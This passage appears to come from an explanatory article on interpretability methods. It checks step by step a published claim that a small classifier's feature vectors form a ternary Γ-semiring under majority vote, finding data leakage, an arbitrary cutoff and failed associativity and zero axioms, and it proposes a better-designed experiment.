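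One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most studies already do. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. A failed linear test could mean either that the network doesn't use the variable or that it stores it non-linearly. The cancellation result used a linear map, so its score of 99.8% is more informative than the same score from an unrestricted map would be.

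Another possible reply is to consider how complex the map is. Sutter and colleagues found that as the Pythia models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A simple map that works is therefore better evidence than a complex one. But they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

Testing the map on fresh inputs shows whether it has only memorized its training cases, but not whether it has learned to carry out the algorithm itself. To check for this, the tester can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, and to a rival algorithm such as the other grouping of x + y + z. If the map scores 99% on the trained network and 98% on the random one, nearly all of the score comes from the map.

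## A published claim checked step by step

In *Ternary Gamma Semirings*, Ruoqi Sun (2026) trains a small network to classify four coloured shapes. Sun claims that the network's four feature vectors, the internal vectors it assigns to the inputs, form a "finite commutative ternary Γ-semiring" whose operation is majority vote. The claim is unusually specific, and Sun names the laws and prints the measured distances between the vectors, so a reader can check most of it by hand.

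A semiring, such as the whole numbers from 0 upwards, has an addition and a multiplication that distributes over it. In a ternary semiring, the multiplication combines three elements at once and is written {a, b, c}. Γ is a set of parameters, each with its own multiplication. Sun's Γ has only one member, so we can ignore it. Majority vote on three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, returns the label that occurs at least twice.

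### Two training inputs and two test inputs

Each input combines one of two colours with one of two shapes. It belongs to class A if its two code numbers match and to class B if they differ.

| Input | Code | Class | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 0, 0 | A | training |
| blue circle | 1, 1 | A | training |
| red circle | 0, 1 | B | testing |
| blue square | 1, 0 | B | testing |

An ordinary network with two hidden layers got both training inputs right and both test inputs wrong. Sun reports this as 100% and 0% accuracy and concludes that standard networks cannot apply a rule to new combinations. But both training labels were A, so always answering A fits the training data perfectly and scores 0% on the test. Even a person who saw only these two examples would have no reason to think there was a second class, B. Sun adds that the failure persisted across random seeds and architectures,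 as one would expect from such data.

The second network classified both test inputs correctly, for 100% accuracy. Its training objective, which Sun calls a logic loss, has one term for each of the six pairs of inputs. Two terms pull inputs of the same class together, and four push inputs of different classes apart. Five of the six terms involve a test input, and together they specify which inputs belong in the same class. The network therefore trained on both test inputs and on their grouping, although Sun describes them as unseen. Its accuracy shows that training separated the classes as specified, but doesn't show whether the network can generalize.

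Sun also changed the classifier to one that averages the two class A vectors into a prototype and assigns inputs far from it to class B. Without the prototype, the network trained with the logic loss also scored 0%. Sun gives no score for the ordinary network with a prototype. That score would help separate the effect of the logic loss from the effect of the prototype.

Random guessing would get both test inputs right a quarter of the time. Since the task has only four inputs, a more convincing test would need a larger task.

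### Majority vote comes from the averaging

The network takes one input and returns eight numbers. It never combines three elements, so Sun defines the operation outside the network. To compute φ(a, b, c), Sun averages the three feature vectors and returns the label of the nearer class centre (0 for A, 1 for B). This gave the majority label for all 64 triples of inputs.

That check is complete, but the distances between the vectors make its result almost inevitable. The two class A vectors are 0.003 apart and the two class B vectors 0.009, while vectors from different classes are about 2.04 apart, so each class is practically a single point. If one of the three vectors comes from B, the average lies a third of the way from A to B, 0.68 from A's centre and 1.36 from B's. If two come from B, these distances are reversed.

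Much looser clusters would give the same result. The average of a mixed triple lies about 0.34 from the midpoint between the centres. If every vector is within distance r of its class centre, the average can shift by at most r, so φ is majority vote whenever r is below 0.34. In Sun's network, r is below 0.005.

The result also doesn't depend on the network having learned the right rule. If the logic loss had grouped the inputs by colour, training would still have pushed toward two tight clusters and φ would still be majority vote, even though the network would put two of the four inputs in the wrong class.

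Even the choice of majority vote is Sun's and not the network's, because it follows from placing the cutoff halfway between the two centres. Other cutoffs turn the same four vectors into different operations:

| Vectors from B | Position of the average between A and B | Cutoff at 20% | Cutoff at 50% | Cutoff at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | A | A | A |
| 1 | 33% | B | A | A |
| 2 | 67% | B | B | A |
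| 3 | 100% | B | B | B |
| **Operation** | | OR | majority | AND |

OR returns B if any of the inputs is B, and AND returns B only if all three are.

### Feature vectors or class labels?

Sun defines the carrier set T as the four feature vectors and uses ordinary vector addition. T isn't closed under addition. The vectors for red square and blue circle begin with −0.286 and −0.287, so their sum begins with −0.573, but none of the four vectors does. No finite set of vectors is closed under addition unless it contains only the zero vector, because for any nonzero v, the vectors v, 2v, 3v and so on are all different. T also lacks the zero vector, which is the identity element for addition.

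φ leaves the carrier set as well, since it returns a label, like the digit classifier described earlier. Sun marks the idempotent law φ(a, a, a) = a as verified, but for feature vectors the law needs a return path from labels to vectors. If class A always returns the vector for red square, then three blue circles give red square, and the law fails for blue circle. With one stored vector per class, it fails for two of the four elements.

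Another option is to return whichever of the four vectors is nearest to the average. The idempotent law then holds for all four, but Sun also lists a majority axiom, φ(a, a, b) = a, which now fails for some vectors. Red square is 2.036 from red circle and blue circle is 2.040 from it, so red square lies slightly closer to class B. The average of two blue circles and one red circle lies a third of the way from blue circle to red circle, where red square is the nearest vector. The axiom requires blue circle, which has the same label as red square but is a different element.

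Sun acknowledges a problem of this kind, writing that associativity fails for individual elements but holds for classes. Sun describes it as holding "up to isomorphism", where the isomorphisms link the two members of each class. We can check associativity for classes using the labels alone, because the two classes form a congruence for φ: for each pattern of labels, all eight triples gave the same result.

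### Majority vote is not associative

With a three-input operation, there are three ways to combine five elements in a fixed order:

- first grouping: {{a, b, c}, d, e}
- middle grouping: {a, {b, c, d}, e}
- last grouping: {a, b, {c, d, e}}

The usual associative law requires all three groupings to give the same result, and majority breaks it on the labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. In the first grouping, the majority of 1, 1, 0 is 1, and the majority of 1, 0, 0 is then 0. In the last grouping, the majority of 0, 0, 0 is 0, and the majority of 1, 1, 0 is then 1.

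There are only 32 sequences of five labels when each label is 0 or 1, so a complete check is short. Majority vote is symmetric on all 8 triples of labels and idempotent on both labels, but it breaks the associative law for 6 of the 32 sequences. The table shows three of them, and swapping 0 and 1 in each gives the other three.

| Labels | First grouping | Middle grouping | Last grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
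| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some definitions compare only two of the three groupings. Sun's statement of the associative law equates the first and middle groupings. The definition of a ternary semiring that Sun restates has no associative law, and neither does the definition in *Computational and Categorical Frameworks of Finite Ternary Γ-Semirings* (Gokavarapu and Rao, 2025), which Sun cites. Two companion papers, *Finite Structure and Radical Theory of Commutative Ternary Γ-Semirings* and *Prime and Semiprime Ideals in Commutative Ternary Γ-Semirings* (both Gokavarapu and Rao, 2025), include an associative law that equates the first and last groupings.

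| Version of the law | Sequences that violate it |
|---|---|
| first = middle (Sun) | 4 of 32 |
| first = last (the two companion papers) | 4 of 32 |
| all three equal (usual definition) | 6 of 32 |

Majority vote therefore fails every version. Each label stands for two feature vectors, so Sun's version fails for 128 of the 1,024 sequences of five vectors. In each, one grouping gives class A and the other class B. Isomorphisms within a class can't connect the two results, so the law Sun marks as verified for class labels is false.

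Symmetry and idempotence do little to single out majority vote. On two labels, a symmetric and idempotent operation is fully determined by what it returns for one 1 and for two 1s. That leaves four possibilities:

| Operation | Result for one 1 | Result for two 1s | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | yes |
| OR | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Sum modulo 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | no |

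Majority vote is the only one of the four that isn't associative.

More operations satisfy these laws as the number of elements grows. *Associative, idempotent, symmetric, and order-preserving operations on chains* (Devillet and Teheux, 2018) shows that the number of two-input operations on n ordered elements with all four properties in its title is the nth Catalan number, which is 2 for two elements and 14 for four.

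### An absorbing zero rules out majority vote

Sun's definition requires an absorbing zero, though not associativity. That is, {0, a, b} = 0 for all a and b, much as multiplying by 0 gives 0. Sun's majority axiom requires φ(0, a, a) = a. Together these give a = 0 for every a, so both can hold only if the carrier set has a single element. Sun's main theorem therefore cannot apply to the four vectors or to the two labels, whichever addition one chooses.

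The remaining requirements are less of a problem on labels. φ is symmetric, and if OR serves as addition, it also obeys the distributive law

φ(a OR b, c, d) = φ(a, c, d) OR φ(b, c, d).

If c and d are equal, both sides equal c. If they differ, the majority matches the remaining input, so both sides equal a OR b. Majority vote fails only the absorbing-zero requirement. Three-input AND satisfies every requirement, including associativity, so an 80% cutoff would have given Sun a commutative ternary semiring on two labels.

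Part of the error seems to come from the literature that Sun relied on. Gokavarapu and Rao's example of a "Boolean-type" ternary semiring is a two-element table for majority vote. It gives {0, 1, 1} = 1, but their own axioms require 0. Their "modular" example, a + b + c modulo 3, also breaks the axioms because it gives {0, 1, 1} = 2. This means they don't provide a reliable list of structures that obey the axioms.

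The list doesn't match Sun's description either. Sun states that the learned structure is isomorphic to a Boolean-type one with four elements and one parameter, and that this is unique in the enumeration. *Finite Structure and Radical Theory* reports three structures of that size and calls them "truncated and cyclic hybrids". In both that paper and the companion paper on computational frameworks, the Boolean type with one parameter has two elements. An isomorphism would also require a one-to-one matching of elements that preserves both operations, but Sun only lists shared traits, such as idempotence and symmetry.

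### A proposal that penalizes violations

Gokavarapu and Rao (2025), in *Ternary Γ-Semirings as a Novel Algebraic Framework for Learnable Symbolic Reasoning*, propose an operator that takes three vectors and returns a fourth, so its outputs can serve as inputs. They call it the Neural Ternary Semiring and intend it for facts with three parts, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Like Ong and Veličković, they add a penalty for violating associativity to the training objective, along with penalties for violating distributivity. Leaving out the parameters from Γ, the penalties average these squared differences over sampled vectors:

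|{x, y, {u, v, w}} − {{x, y, u}, v, w}|²

|{x + y, u, v} − {x, u, v} − {y, u, v}|²

The second has counterparts for the other two positions. Sun's logic loss has no comparable term, because all its terms involve distances between pairs of vectors.

Gokavarapu and Rao describe their results as hypothesized and ran no experiments. They state a theorem that if the penalties fall to zero and the network's parameters converge, the final operator obeys both laws. This follows almost directly from how the penalties are defined, and it doesn't show that training can bring them to zero.

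Training can't make one of the paper's two designs satisfy all the distributive laws. That design returns a weighted average of its three inputs, with weights that add up to 1, so {x, x, x} = x. Under the distributive laws, doubling any one input doubles the result, so doubling all three multiplies it by eight, and {2x, 2x, 2x} should be 8x. But the weighted average is 2x, which differs from 8x for any nonzero x, whatever the weights.

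The other design passes its result through a nonlinear activation function, which the proposal does not specify. A common choice sets negative values to 0. But distributivity also requires {−x, y, z} = −{x, y, z}, and if neither {−x, y, z} nor {x, y, z} can be negative, both must be 0. The only such operator that obeys the law exactly therefore always returns the zero vector. Gokavarapu and Rao warn that poor initialization could lead to all-zero solutions, but with this activation function, lowering the distributivity penalty to zero has the same effect. An operator that violates the law slightly might still be useful, but only experiments could show whether it is.

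The factor of eight also affects Sun's claim, because it means no operation on vectors can be both idempotent and distributive over ordinary addition, except on the zero vector. An idempotent ternary semiring of feature vectors therefore requires a different addition.

### Wording that fits the evidence

Sun's measurements support a narrower statement: "The network maps the four inputs to two tight clusters. If we average any three of the feature vectors and choose the nearer class centre, we get the majority label. This operation is symmetric and idempotent on the labels." The first sentence describes the network, and the rest follows from the clusters and the averaging rule.

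Sun goes further and makes a causal claim, writing that learned representations generalize "because they internalize algebraic axioms". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match such claims to their evidence. Observations can establish that two things occur together, but showing that one affects the other takes an intervention. Showing that a particular output would have been different takes still stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers often describe observations in causal language.

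A thought experiment is enough to test the causal claim here. Moving φ's cutoff to 80% replaces majority vote with AND, which breaks the majority axiom. The classifier never uses φ, so its accuracy stays at 100%. The axiom therefore can't be the reason for the accuracy.

To support the stronger claim that the feature vectors themselves form a ternary semiring, an experiment would need several changes:

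1. Use a larger task, for example ten colours and ten shapes, where the class depends on whether the two code numbers add up to an even number. Train on examples of both classes, and keep 20 of the 100 combinations out of every term of the loss.
2. Have the network compute both operations, one that multiplies three vectors and one that adds two, with vectors as outputs. Specify the zero vector or another element as the identity for addition.
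3. Define the carrier set as the feature vectors plus everything the two operations produce from them, up to a stated depth.
4. Set the tolerance well below the distance between different elements. In Sun's network, a tolerance of 0.01 would merge the four vectors into two, because the members of each class are at most 0.009 apart.
5. Test the absorbing zero, distributivity and all three groupings on vectors from the held-out combinations, and fix the acceptable violation rate in advance.
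6. Repeat the test on a network trained with randomly assigned classes. If it scores equally well, the laws have nothing to do with the rule that the first network learned.

Such an experiment could succeed, because suitable operations on vectors exist. For vectors with entries between 0 and 1, let addition take the larger entry in each position and let multiplication take the smallest of the three. With the zero vector as zero, these operations satisfy every axiom, and multiplication is symmetric, idempotent and associative. If multiplication took the middle entry instead, which is majority vote when the entries are 0 and 1, it would again fail the test for an absorbing zero. Therefore, no experiment can support the full claim as Sun words it, and the claim would have to drop either "majority vote" or "ternary semiring".
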